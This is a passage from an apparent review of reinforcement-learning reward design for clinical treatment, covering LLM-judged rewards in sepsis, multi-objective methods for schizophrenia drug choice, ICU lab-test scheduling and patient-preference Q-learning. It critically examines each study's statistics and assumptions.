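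The controls partly address this. Adjusting for initial severity removes differences that those six measurements capture, but not the later deterioration that leads doctors to raise the dose. Like CN-PR, the NEWS2 reward gives feedback at every step, but its coefficients are smaller, so frequent feedback alone doesn't explain CN-PR's results.

Tan and colleagues use the random policy, which chooses among the 25 dose combinations with equal probability, to show that distance from an arbitrary policy doesn't predict outcomes. They describe its associations as weak or inconsistent, which is correct for death but not for recovery from shock. Patients one standard deviation farther from the random policy came out of shock 4.17 hours sooner (95% interval 3.5 to 4.84), an effect nearly as large as the survival policy's but in the opposite direction. A plausible reason is that a random dose is closest,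 on average, to a middling one. Patients who receive no drugs are therefore far from the random policy, and they also tend to leave shock early. Distance from a policy can evidently predict recovery even when the policy contains no medical knowledge. A fixed low-dose policy would have been a more demanding control, but the study did not include one.

### The Amsterdam patients

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients with sepsis from a hospital in Amsterdam, 966 of whom died. Some measurements were missing there, so they trained a second version of the reward in Boston on the measurements both hospitals had, then applied it in Amsterdam without further training. It correlated with death at −0.69 and with organ-support-free days at 0.74, compared with −0.76 and 0.68 for the survival reward. They used no Amsterdam summaries or scores to train the reward, so this is good evidence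 that it learned something about patients' condition that holds beyond one hospital.

The evidence about treatment is weaker. With new policies trained on the Amsterdam records, CN-PR was again about level with the survival reward on death (0.54 against 0.58). It was ahead on support-free days (−0.59 against −0.52), but the intervals overlap. This time, distance from the random policy also predicted death, with a coefficient of 0.24 and an interval of 0.12 to 0.37. Sicker patients receive more drugs in both Amsterdam and Boston, so any bias from severity would appear in both places, and testing at a second hospital can't remove it.

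### Other ways to use a language model as a judge

In CN-PR, the language model grades the whole course of treatment and a neural network determines which steps get the credit. Xu and colleagues, who designed the medR reward, tested a baseline in which a language model assigns the credit instead. They gave a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, a patient's complete trajectory and outcome, and it had to distribute a total of +15 for survival or −15 for death over the steps it rated most important.

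They concluded that language models are ill-suited to this task. With the outcome available, the model tended to assign positive or negative rewards along the entire trajectory, whatever the quality of the individual decisions. They also report that in dialysis, the resulting policy matched doctors' doses 50.6% of the time, against 66.4% for medR. That comparison is uneven because this version of medR used GPT-4. With GPT-OSS-20B, medR reached 53.8%, which is 3.2 points above the resulting policy and well within the variation between runs.

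The language model's rewards did better on estimated returns than the conclusion suggests. In sepsis they gave a return of −17.9, far above the −45.3 from a reward for survival alone but below the −12.4 from medR with the same language model. In dialysis they matched medR. These returns were calculated with a reward written by another language model, which may favor similar rewards. Still, a model given only the trajectory and its outcome seems to have distributed credit usefully across the trajectory, even if hindsight distorted it.

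One way to avoid hindsight is to collect judgments at the moment of decision, when nobody yet knows how the patient will fare. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using the occasions when clinicians override an AI system's advice, each of which is a comparison between the recommended treatment and the chosen one. But clinicians override advice for different reasons. An experienced internist may reject a drug because the patient's potassium is too high, and a new nurse practitioner may reject the same drug because it is unfamiliar. The Bradley-Terry model would count both as the same preference, so *Learning from Disagreement* estimates the clinician's competence separately. It also accounts for how the clinic is paid, since a referral to a cardiologist may be preferred when insurers pay for each service but not when they pay for results.

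## Keeping treatment goals separate in psychiatry and intensive care

A reward learned from comparisons is still a single number, so the policy that maximizes it makes one trade-off between survival, side effects and other outcomes. Some researchers leave that trade-off open until a doctor and a patient choose. Lizotte and colleagues, who developed this approach for schizophrenia, argue that trial data can show how a drug affects symptoms and body weight, but not which matters more to a particular patient. They also don't want to ask for the patient's priorities in advance, because a patient who states her priorities and receives one recommendation can't tell whether a slightly different answer would have led to another drug.

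### Adding up each goal separately

With several goals, the reward at each step is a vector, and so is the return:

**G** = **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …

Suppose a patient taking a drug receives rewards of 10 for symptom relief and −2 for weight gain in the first six months, then 5 and −4 in the next six. Without discounting, her return is the vector (15, −6). A policy's value is the average return vector over patients.

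One policy is rarely best on every goal, so researchers compute a set of policies. Some researchers look for the best policy for each possible weighting of the goals. Others look for the whole Pareto front, which can include policies that are not best under any weighting.

### Solving for every weight at once

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) explain their method with an example of four treatments for one patient state at the last decision. The first goal has weight 1 − δ and the second has weight δ, so a treatment that scores 0.8 on the first goal and 0.2 on the second has a value of 0.8(1 − δ) + 0.2δ.

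| Treatment | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Each treatment's value is a linear function of δ, so the program only has to find the values of δ at which a different treatment becomes the best. Treatments 1 and 2 have equal value when 0.8 − 0.6δ = 0.5 + 0.1δ, which gives δ ≈ 0.43.

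For earlier decisions, backward induction has to carry back a value for every δ instead of one number. The value of the state in the table follows treatment 1's line up to δ = 0.43, then bends there and at 0.75. If an earlier treatment leads with equal probability to this state or to another whose best treatment changes at 0.5, the earlier treatment's value bends at 0.43, 0.5 and 0.75. The program stores these points and compares treatments within each straight stretch between them.

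With real patients, a regression replaces the averaging, and each patient in the data can add more bends. Lizotte and colleagues simulated trials the size of a large depression study, with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions. In theory the first decision could have had about 15 million bends, but the median was 3,160, and the calculation took about six seconds.

The result is a range of weights for each treatment. In *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a poster on the same method, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy turn one such range into advice that a patient should take treatment 9 if she would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief for one point of better functioning. Giving up exactly 7 points corresponds to a δ of 7/8, or 0.875, but the patient can use the advice without knowing δ.

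### The schizophrenia trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs. Most patients started on one of five randomly assigned drugs and could switch at any monthly visit. If the first drug had not controlled their symptoms, they had an even chance of receiving clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors usually keep as a last resort, and otherwise received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. Patients who stopped because of side effects received one of those three or ziprasidone.

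The three rewards were symptoms, body mass index (BMI) and quality of life, all measured at the end of each patient's time in the study. Lizotte and colleagues converted each measure to percentiles of the scores at the start of the trial, with higher always better. The state at each decision was the severity of the patient's symptoms. The table shows the results for symptoms and BMI.

| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only BMI counts | Never best |
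|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | A drug other than clozapine | – |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

After poor symptom control, clozapine was the best choice unless the patient put a very high weight on BMI. After side effects, risperidone was also the best choice for patients who put moderate weight on both goals.

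When quality of life was added as a goal, the balance between it and symptoms usually made no difference to the recommended drug for a given weight on BMI. Lizotte and colleagues suspect that this is because patients whose symptoms are under control also tend to have a better quality of life. For patients with average symptoms, the best first drug was either olanzapine or ziprasidone, and ziprasidone was best over a wider range of weights when symptoms counted for less.

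These ranges are less exact than they look because the analysis did not correct for missing data or report uncertainty. The difference between a drug that is "never best" and one that ranks above it may be small enough that chance could explain it.

The ranges also depend on the units. With percentiles, a δ of 0.5 means that one percentile of symptoms is worth one percentile of BMI. Suppose the best drug changes from risperidone to ziprasidone at δ = 0.6. Multiplying the BMI reward by 50 moves the change to about 0.03, so a patient who sets δ to 0.5 because she cares about both goals gets ziprasidone instead of risperidone. Lizotte and colleagues ran the analysis with this multiplier and found that the other two drugs were best only in a narrow range of δ near zero. The drugs still came in the same order, and the exact method still found all three, but a program that tried only δ = 0, 0.1,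 0.2 and so on might have missed risperidone.

### A compromise that no weight selects

Changing the units can't repair another weakness of weighted sums. Suppose three drugs have these expected scores for symptoms and BMI, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Drug | Symptoms | BMI | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest weighted sum. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, and C is the only drug that helps with both goals. A patient who judges a drug by the worse of its two results would choose C.

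Multiplying either column by a constant still leaves no w for which C is best. Taking square roots changes this, because it makes the first improvements on each goal count for more than later ones. C then scores 0.67 on both goals and is best for any w between 0.33 and 0.67. Lizotte and colleagues considered such curved formulas but found them much harder to compute over a sequence of decisions, and harder to interpret.

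A coin toss between A and B gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both goals. This is a reasonable defense of the weighted sum for a health service that cares only about averages. But every patient would end up with either uncontrolled symptoms or severe weight gain, and a patient who wants to avoid both has good reason to reject the coin toss.

### From one best drug to a list

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, criticize the earlier method because its weighted sums can eliminate a treatment that balances the goals. In their example, two drugs score (1, 9) and (9, 1), and weighted sums eliminate a third that scores (4.9, 4.9). They also object that the method assumes the same weights at every decision, although experience with a drug may change what a patient wants.

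Lizotte and Laber therefore recommend every drug that no other drug dominates. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) introduced the idea of a policy that returns a set of actions and leaves the choice to the user, and applied it to a single reward. With several rewards, the last decision is simple, but the value of a first drug depends on which second drug the patient will later pick from the list, so the program has to calculate that value once for each possible later policy. For patients who switched because of side effects, the lists allowed more than 10¹²⁴ later policies. Lizotte and Laber kept only those that a linear formula in the patient's measurements could produce, which left 1,213.

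A first drug stays on the list if it can be paired with at least one later policy such that no other pair of first drug and later policy dominates that pair. A stricter version requires this for every later policy, which protects patients who choose badly from the later list. The next table gives the results for the first drug in CATIE, which had 1,460 patients, with symptoms and BMI as the goals.

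| Rule for keeping a drug | Average number kept, out of 5 | Patient states in which the rule removes a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weight | 2.26 | 100% |
| Not dominated with at least one later policy | 4.14 | 68% |
| The same, but ignoring differences of up to 2.5 percentiles | 4.30 | 55% |
| Ignoring the same differences, but not dominated with any later policy | 2.56 | 100% |

Ignoring small differences makes sense, since a doctor would not rule out a drug over one percentile of BMI. But if a rule eliminates any drug that is clearly worse than another on one goal and at most slightly better on the rest, the result can depend on which other drugs are considered. Suppose differences of up to 0.5 don't matter, and three drugs score (4.9, 4.9), (3.0, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). The rule eliminates the second drug because it is much worse than the first on one goal and only slightly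 better on the other. It eliminates the third for the same reason when compared with the second, but not when compared with the first, because the third is 0.7 better than the first on the second goal. A doctor who considers only the first and third drugs would therefore keep both, but adding the second would remove the third. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by eliminating a drug only if it is no better than another on any goal and clearly worse on at least one. They attach a warning to drugs that are much worse on one goal in return for a trivial gain on another, and the third row of the table leaves those out too.

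Lizotte and Laber hold that if two rules are both acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is better. But a list of four drugs out of five hardly narrows the decision, and more goals make the list longer. If scores on different goals were unrelated, the chance that one of two drugs beats the other on every goal would be one half with two goals, a quarter with three, and less than 2% with seven. Medical goals are often related, so the list grows more slowly, but it still grew in the 2012 analysis when Lizotte and colleagues added quality of life as a goal. Perphenazine and quetiapine, which had never been the best first drug, each became best for some patients under some weights.

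The stricter rule keeps the list short, but it removes drugs that would suit a patient who chooses well later. Lizotte and Laber also propose showing the doctor the expected result of each drug on each goal, so that she can see the trade-offs. This is manageable with five drugs and two goals, but it would be much harder in sepsis, with 25 dose combinations to consider every four hours.

### Laboratory tests in intensive care

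In intensive care, researchers have used separate goals to decide when to order blood tests. A test may reveal that a patient needs treatment, but it costs money and takes blood from the patient. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) cites estimates that about 95% of intensive care patients have low hemoglobin by the third day, and that blood tests account for almost half of the variation in how much transfused blood patients receive.

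One study used the records of 6,060 admissions to learn when to order each of four tests: white blood cell count, lactate, and two measures of kidney function, creatinine and urea nitrogen. A statistical model first estimated each patient's condition for each hour. The program then used four separate rewards to decide every hour whether to order a test.

| Goal | Reward for ordering a test |
|---|---|
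| Catch deterioration | 1 if the estimated SOFA score has risen by 2 or more in the past hour |
| Guide treatment | 1 for each type of treatment given in the next hour, such as antibiotics or dialysis |
| Learn something new | The gap between the estimated value and the last measured one, above a minimum |
| Avoid cost | −exp(−t/6), where t is the number of hours since the last test |

The penalty for repeating a test is 0.85 after one hour and 0.02 after a day. The reward for guiding treatment assumes that a test done shortly before a treatment probably influenced the decision to treat, although doctors may have had other reasons.

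The program learns four Q-values for each action, one per goal. In every round of learning, it discards any action that another action beats on all four and keeps the rest. This often leaves both ordering and waiting as options. To choose between them, Cheng and colleagues have the policy order a test only if ordering looks better than waiting on the three goals other than cost, and no more than a set amount worse on cost. Without this allowance, the policy would rarely order anything, because a test costs more than no test. They tuned the amount until the policy recommended about as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training data. If the policy recommends nothing for 24 hours, it orders one test anyway.

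The tuned allowance sets how much extra cost is acceptable, so the analysts still decide part of the trade-off. A hospital could change the allowance, but doctors and patients don't choose it at the bedside.

Cheng and colleagues report that, on 2,424 held-out admissions, their policy recommended 12,358 white cell counts, 44% fewer than the 22,172 that doctors ordered. It recommended 27% fewer lactate tests. When the policy recommended a test several times between two of the doctors' orders, they counted only the first recommendation. They argue that this is fair because the later recommendations ignore the result that the first test would have given. But it also means that no policy can exceed the doctors' total by more than one test per admission, even if it recommends a test every hour. Since they had tuned the policy to recommend about as many tests as doctors order, much of the reduction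 probably comes from this counting rule.

The timing results have a similar problem. The table shows the average number of hours between a test and the start of a major treatment.

| Test | Doctors' orders | Policy's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| White cell count | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Creatinine | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Urea nitrogen | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Lactate | 14.4 | 15.9 |

For each treatment, Cheng and colleagues looked for the earliest test order or recommendation in the previous 48 hours. A policy that often recommends tests will tend to have an early one in that window, whether or not it predicts the treatment. Even a well-timed test helps only if its result would have led the doctor to act sooner, and past records can't show that.

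The recommended tests were also about twice as informative as the doctors' tests, measured by how far the result differed from the forecast. This is better evidence that the policy avoids redundant tests, although the training rewarded much the same quantity and most of the "true" values came from a model. *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting using Deep RL* (2019) addressed the related problem of when to take measurements to forecast events.

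### Treatments of nearly equal value

A program can also let doctors weigh some goals themselves, without defining a reward for each one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that uses survival as its only reward and lists all treatments that come close to the best one. The doctor then chooses among them based on factors the program doesn't account for, such as side effects, cost or the patient's wishes.

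Their guarantee covers the worst case, in which the doctor always picks the worst treatment on the list. If V*(s) is the value of the best policy in state s, the value of the list must satisfy

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

where ζ is the acceptable loss, for example 5%. Tang and colleagues prefer a percentage to a fixed number of points, because a loss of 5 points is small for a patient whose value is 100 but takes away a quarter of the value for a very sick patient at 20.

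Listing every treatment whose Q-value is within 5% of the best can allow large losses over time, because each Q-value assumes the best choices from then on. Over the 18 decisions in a 72-hour sepsis record, a doctor who lost 5% at each would end up with 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best possible value. Tang and colleagues therefore change the Q-learning update to use the lowest Q-value among the treatments currently listed for the next state, instead of the highest Q-value in that state. They prove that this works if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis data meet neither condition, since patients can return to a state and death has a reward of −100.

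In a test on 20,940 patients with sepsis, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment at a 5% margin. The average value of the listed treatments was 84.3 by one method of off-policy evaluation and 89.7 by another, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the single best policy and 73.1 for the doctors. The loss relative to the best policy is therefore 8% by the first estimate and 3% by the second. An average loss of 8% exceeds the 5% margin, which was supposed to hold even in the worst case, but the estimates are too noisy to show that the method failed.

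Many of the lists make medical sense. They often group similar amounts of fluid, and they are longer for healthier patients, whose survival depends less on the exact dose. But the program also rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that either choice leads to a similar outcome. Alternatively, the records may contain too few comparable patients to tell the two apart, in which case a doctor shouldn't take the list to mean that either choice is acceptable.

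The margin also limits how much a patient's wishes can affect the choice of treatment. Suppose three treatments offer a 90%, 87% and 80% chance of survival. A 5% margin allows anything above 85.5%, so the list excludes the third treatment, even if the patient would accept it to avoid weeks on a ventilator. A method with separate goals would keep that treatment as long as no other treatment dominated it.

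### Policies that take the weights as an input

Lizotte and colleagues' exact calculation suits trials with a few decisions and a few treatments. For longer sequences of decisions, researchers usually train a preference-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, **w**), which is one neural network that receives the weights along with the patient's state. The user can then change the weights without retraining, and the recommended treatment should change accordingly.

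Such a policy still needs a reward for each goal. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn these rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. A judge compares two trajectory segments under stated weights for the goals, and the program finds a vector of rewards that fits the judge's answers. They tested the method on energy management and highway driving, among other tasks, but not on medicine. A doctor would have to judge which of two treatment courses is better if survival counts for 70% and comfort for 30%, which is arguably harder than choosing the better course overall.

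In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) tested preference-conditioned policies on intensive care records, with survival and a short stay as the goals. Three algorithms took the weights on these goals as an input. PEDA DT is a transformer that predicts the next treatment from the sequence so far, while conditioned and adaptive CPQL are forms of Q-learning that penalize treatments missing from the records. The three comparison algorithms, behavior cloning (which imitates doctors) and two kinds of Q-learning (CQL and DDQN), used a fixed reward with equal weights.

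Bansal and Sharma used two methods to evaluate all six at eleven weights. Importance sampling gives more influence to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the policy's Q-values from the records. The table shows results for three of the weights, with confidence interval widths in parentheses. For fitted Q-evaluation, no interval is wider than 0.003.

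| Algorithm | Importance sampling: stay only | Equal weights | Survival only | Fitted Q-evaluation: stay only | Equal weights | Survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.911 (0.038) | 0.714 (0.467) | 0.707 (0.918) | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.912 (0.007) | 0.874 (0.387) | 0.760 (0.889) | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
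| Behavior cloning | 0.904 (0.005) | 0.475 (0.393) | 0.045 (0.824) | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| CQL | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.883 (0.006) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.664 (0.032) | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT adapts well to different priorities and that adaptable policies are a promising replacement for fixed ones. Their results offer limited support for this. When only survival counts, PEDA DT ranks first by importance sampling, but its interval is so wide that the ranking means little. DDQN is ahead by fitted Q-evaluation at the three highest weights on survival, which are probably the ones most doctors would use. The two CPQL algorithms, which also adapt to the weights, do worst by fitted Q-evaluation at every weight.

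Estimated by importance sampling, CQL scores 0.883 and DDQN scores 0.664 at all eleven weightings of short stays against survival. Bansal and Sharma attribute flat scores to training with a fixed trade-off. But even if a policy never changes, its score should change linearly with the weight, as behavior cloning's does. For both scores to stay flat, each algorithm would have to score the same on survival as on short stays, which suggests a fault in the estimates.

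The comparison also favors the adaptable policies, because the fixed ones trained only with equal weights. A fairer test would train a separate fixed policy for each weighting and measure how much performance the adaptable policy loses by covering them all. At equal weights, which the fixed policies were trained for, CQL was level with PEDA DT by importance sampling and slightly behind it by fitted Q-evaluation. Bansal and Sharma don't report the number of patients or explain how the reward for a short stay applies to patients who die early, whose stays are also short.

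### When moving the weight has the wrong effect

The benchmark combines survival and length of stay into one score at each weight, so readers can't see whether putting more weight on survival led to a policy under which more patients would survive. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show that this omission matters in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They trained one program that received the weights and two that did not, and had them play three video games with three goals each.

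The usual measures often failed to show which program users could control. One of them, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of the program's results matches or beats on every goal. In Snake, a program that ignored the user's weights scored 1.17, while the one that received them scored 1.02. In a team battle game, the scores were 1.33 and 0.37, respectively. A program can score well on hypervolume by playing well, even if it ignores what the user asks for.

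De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead tried 30 sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on each goal and the reward earned for it. In Tetris, the correlations were 0.70, 0.73 and 0.87, so giving a goal more weight generally increased its reward. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the goal concerning the snake's own death but −0.66 for the goal concerning corpses, so giving the corpse goal more weight tended to reduce its reward.

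With two goals and exact solutions, raising the weight on survival can't lead to a policy with lower survival. Such a policy would have to do better on the other goal, so it would already have been the better choice at the lower weight, where the other goal counted for more. If survival does fall, the program has not found the best policy for at least one of the weights. Neural networks trained on hospital records are at least as likely to miss the best policy as networks that can play a game without limit.

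Researchers can run the same check without trying a policy on patients by estimating survival and length of stay separately for each weight. The estimates would be uncertain, and a weak correlation would not always mean the policy was wrong. In the schizophrenia trial, clozapine was the best second drug for most weights after poor symptom control, so a correct policy would usually keep recommending it when the weights changed. Lizotte and colleagues' ranges let a patient see this directly, whereas a neural network that keeps recommending clozapine may be correct or may be failing to account for her preferences.

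## Letting each patient's preferences set the weights

A policy that takes weights as input still needs someone to supply them, and few patients could say whether symptom relief should count for 0.6 or 0.7 of the total. Butler, Laber and colleagues instead estimated the weight from a questionnaire in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2018). They and the biostatisticians who extended their work hold that the right reward differs from patient to patient and a program can infer it from patients' answers or their doctors' choices.

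### From answers to a weight

Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, set out the method in lecture slides. It covers one decision between two treatments. Each patient has a hidden preference h, and the reward is

U = Φ(h)F + [1 − Φ(h)]S

where F is efficacy and S is freedom from side effects, so higher is better for both. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any h into a weight between 0 and 1. At h = 0 the two outcomes count equally. At h = 1 the weight on efficacy is 0.84, so efficacy counts about five times as much as side effects.

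An item-response model, the kind that test designers use to infer ability from exam answers, connects h to the questionnaire. The probability that a patient says yes to question j is

Pⱼ(h) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼh))]

where αⱼ reflects how common a yes is and βⱼ how strongly the answer depends on the preference. The program estimates these numbers from all the patients' answers. It then finds the h at which a patient's expected score equals her actual score:

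Σ βⱼPⱼ(h) = Σ βⱼwⱼ

with wⱼ = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here are two invented patients and three invented statements, with every α set to 0.

| Statement | β | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would accept side effects for better control of my symptoms | 2 | Yes | No |
| I would take a stronger drug if my symptoms came back | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Nausea would bother me less than my symptoms do | 1 | No | No |

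Patient 1 scores 3 and patient 2 scores 1, which gives h = 0.76 and h = −0.76. Their weights on efficacy are therefore 0.78 and 0.22. Two separate regressions, one for each outcome, predict how each patient would do on each drug. Suppose the predictions are the same for both patients:

| | Efficacy | Freedom from side effects | Utility for patient 1 | Utility for patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
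| Drug A | 70 | 40 | 63 | 47 |
| Drug B | 55 | 65 | 57 | 63 |

Patient 1 should take drug A and patient 2 should take drug B. The choice changes at a weight of 0.625.

### What the answers leave open

A questionnaire of this kind shows how a patient's preferences compare with other patients'. The analysts set the zero point and scale of h by assuming a distribution of preferences. If they assume a standard normal distribution, the weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patient in the middle gets a weight of 0.5, even if nearly everyone in the study, including her, would accept severe side effects for a little relief. Butler and colleagues proved that with enough patients and enough questions, the method does as well as one given every patient's true preference, but the proof assumes that the model is correct.

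The weighted sum is easier to defend with two treatments than with three. Butler and colleagues proved that for any utility that ranks a treatment higher when it is better on both outcomes, some weighted sum leads to the same choice between two treatments. This no longer holds with a third treatment, as the earlier example of a compromise drug showed.

Butler and colleagues applied the method to the choice of first drug in CATIE, the schizophrenia trial that Lizotte and colleagues had also used. They compared perphenazine with the four newer drugs as a group, and estimated preferences from nine questions of the Drug Attitude Inventory. Recommendations based on efficacy alone tended to favor the newer drugs, those based on side effects tended to favor perphenazine, and those based on estimated preferences fell in between. Almost any set of weights would give that result, so it doesn't show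 that these weights were right. Another problem is that the inventory measures attitudes to medication, and a patient can distrust drugs in general without wanting to trade efficacy for fewer side effects.

### Quality of life against survival

*Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables* (2021) extends the approach to two decisions in chronic illness. Its method, SAPP-Q-Learning, weighs survival time T against quality-adjusted survival, which is T multiplied by a quality score q between 0 and 1:

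U = Φ(h)qT + [1 − Φ(h)]T

Suppose one treatment gives 300 days at a quality of 0.5 and another gives 240 days at 0.7. The quality-adjusted totals are 150 and 168 days. A patient whose weight on quality is below 0.77 should choose the first treatment, and one with a higher weight should choose the second.

Survival data are often incomplete because the study ends or patients drop out before they die. The method uses only the complete records at the second stage and gives more influence to those that were more likely to be incomplete. If a patient had an 80% chance of having a complete record, that record counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. This works if dropping out is unrelated to survival among patients with the same treatment, characteristics and answers. The assumption fails if patients leave because they are getting worse and the records don't show the decline.

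The method also estimates which patient characteristics should influence the treatment, with confidence intervals. Standard intervals can be unreliable for the first decision because the value of the best second treatment has a kink where the two treatments are equally good. SAPP-Q-Learning therefore computes its intervals by repeating the analysis on random samples smaller than the original dataset. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value 86% to 97% of the time.

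The simulations had 500 or 1,000 patients and two treatment options at each stage, with 15% or 30% of records incomplete. Everyone survived the first 30 days. When the second treatment mattered for most patients, the method chose correctly at both stages for more than 78% of them. When about three quarters of patients would do similarly well on either second treatment, it chose correctly at both stages for 61% to 65%. Choosing at random would be right for 25%. Many errors in the second case made little difference to how patients did, so the percentage understates the method's performance.

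*Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) takes a related approach to randomized trials in diseases such as cancer. Its method learns from patients' moves between states of health and can include preferences about the length and quality of life.

### Many outcomes and uncertain weights

Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, criticized earlier methods for handling only one decision and two outcomes. The paper's current version, *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, allows any number of outcomes and a fixed number of decisions. Each patient has a vector of weights that add up to 1, and her utility is the weighted sum of her outcomes at the end of the study.

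Zitovsky and colleagues don't learn from comparisons of treatment histories because each patient in a trial has only one history and can't compare two of her own. A reward learned from other people's comparisons applies to the whole population. The discharge-summary reward of Tan and colleagues has this limitation.

LUQ-Learning can combine several kinds of answers. Its main example is the BEST trial, in which at least 600 people with chronic low back pain are expected to enroll and be randomized up to twice. Patients choose between two scenarios in each of 12 questions, rank three outcomes by importance, and rate their satisfaction with their last treatment from 1 to 7. The satisfaction rating helps with the missing zero point. If a patient is still dissatisfied after her pain falls but her activity doesn't improve, her rating suggests how much activity matters to her in absolute terms.

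The program estimates a probability distribution over each patient's weights and can use it in three ways. Suppose there is a 55% chance that a patient puts a weight of 0.8 on pain relief and 0.2 on activity, and a 45% chance that the patient puts 0.1 on pain relief and 0.9 on activity.

| Treatment | Pain relief, activity | Utility if the weight is 0.8 | Utility if it is 0.1 | Utility at the average weight |
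|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 4.91 |
| B | 3, 7 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 5.06 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

The mean policy picks B, which has the highest utility at the average weight. The modal policy picks A, because A is most likely to be the patient's own best treatment. The robust policy picks C, whose worst case is the least bad. Zitovsky and colleagues derive limits on how much utility the modal and robust policies can lose compared with the mean policy. In this example, the limit for the modal policy is 3.15 points but the actual loss is 0.15, so the limit can be much too loose to help with the choice.

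In simulations modeled on the BEST trial, LUQ-Learning outperformed earlier preference-based methods, Q-learning with a naive combination of the outcomes, and a policy that maximized the last satisfaction rating. The simulation suits the method well because the second treatment, on average, raises one outcome exactly as much as it lowers another and leaves the third unchanged. An equal-weighted average of the three is therefore the same, on average, under every second treatment, and a program that maximizes it has nothing to learn at that stage. The best treatment depends on which of the two opposed outcomes the patient values more. The simulation therefore tests whether the program can infer patients' preferences, but the simulated patients answered according to the same model that the program fitted.

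### Preferences inferred from doctors' choices

Most hospitals don't collect preference questionnaires. In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2021), Luckett, Laber and colleagues instead estimated the weights from what doctors prescribed, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that doctors try to do what is best by each patient's own standards but sometimes fail.

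In the simplest version, every patient puts the same weight ω on the first of two outcomes, and doctors choose the better treatment with the same probability ρ. For each ω between 0 and 1, the program calculates which treatment would be best for each patient and how often doctors chose it. It keeps the ω that best fits their choices. Other versions let ρ, or both ω and ρ, depend on the patient's characteristics. In simulations with 500 patients whose doctors chose correctly 60% of the time, the learned rule reached a utility of 1.88, compared with 1.90 for the best possible rule and 0.38 for the simulated doctors.

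The real data came from the part of STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder, in which doctors treated patients as they saw fit. Kosorok and colleagues report that this part had 1,437 patients. Antidepressants may relieve depression in these patients but can also set off mania. The table shows the estimated weight on depression when the other outcome was mania and when it was side effects. The gains are improvements over usual care.

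| Version | Weight against mania | Gain | Weight against side effects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ω, fixed ρ | 0.04 | 1.8% | 0.60 | 5.2% |
| Fixed ω, ρ varies | 0.04 | 3.9% | 0.10 | 5.7% |
| Both vary | 0.33 (average) | 8.3% | 0.38 (average) | 6.1% |

Each gain is calculated with the utility that the same version estimated, so the increase down the columns doesn't show that patients would be better off under the more flexible versions. In estimates on held-out patients, all three versions improved both outcomes on average in each analysis. With mania as the second outcome and both ω and ρ varying, the depression score fell from 2.48 to 2.32 and the mania score from 0.87 to 0.80. Unrecorded differences between patients could bias these estimates, as with other estimates from records.

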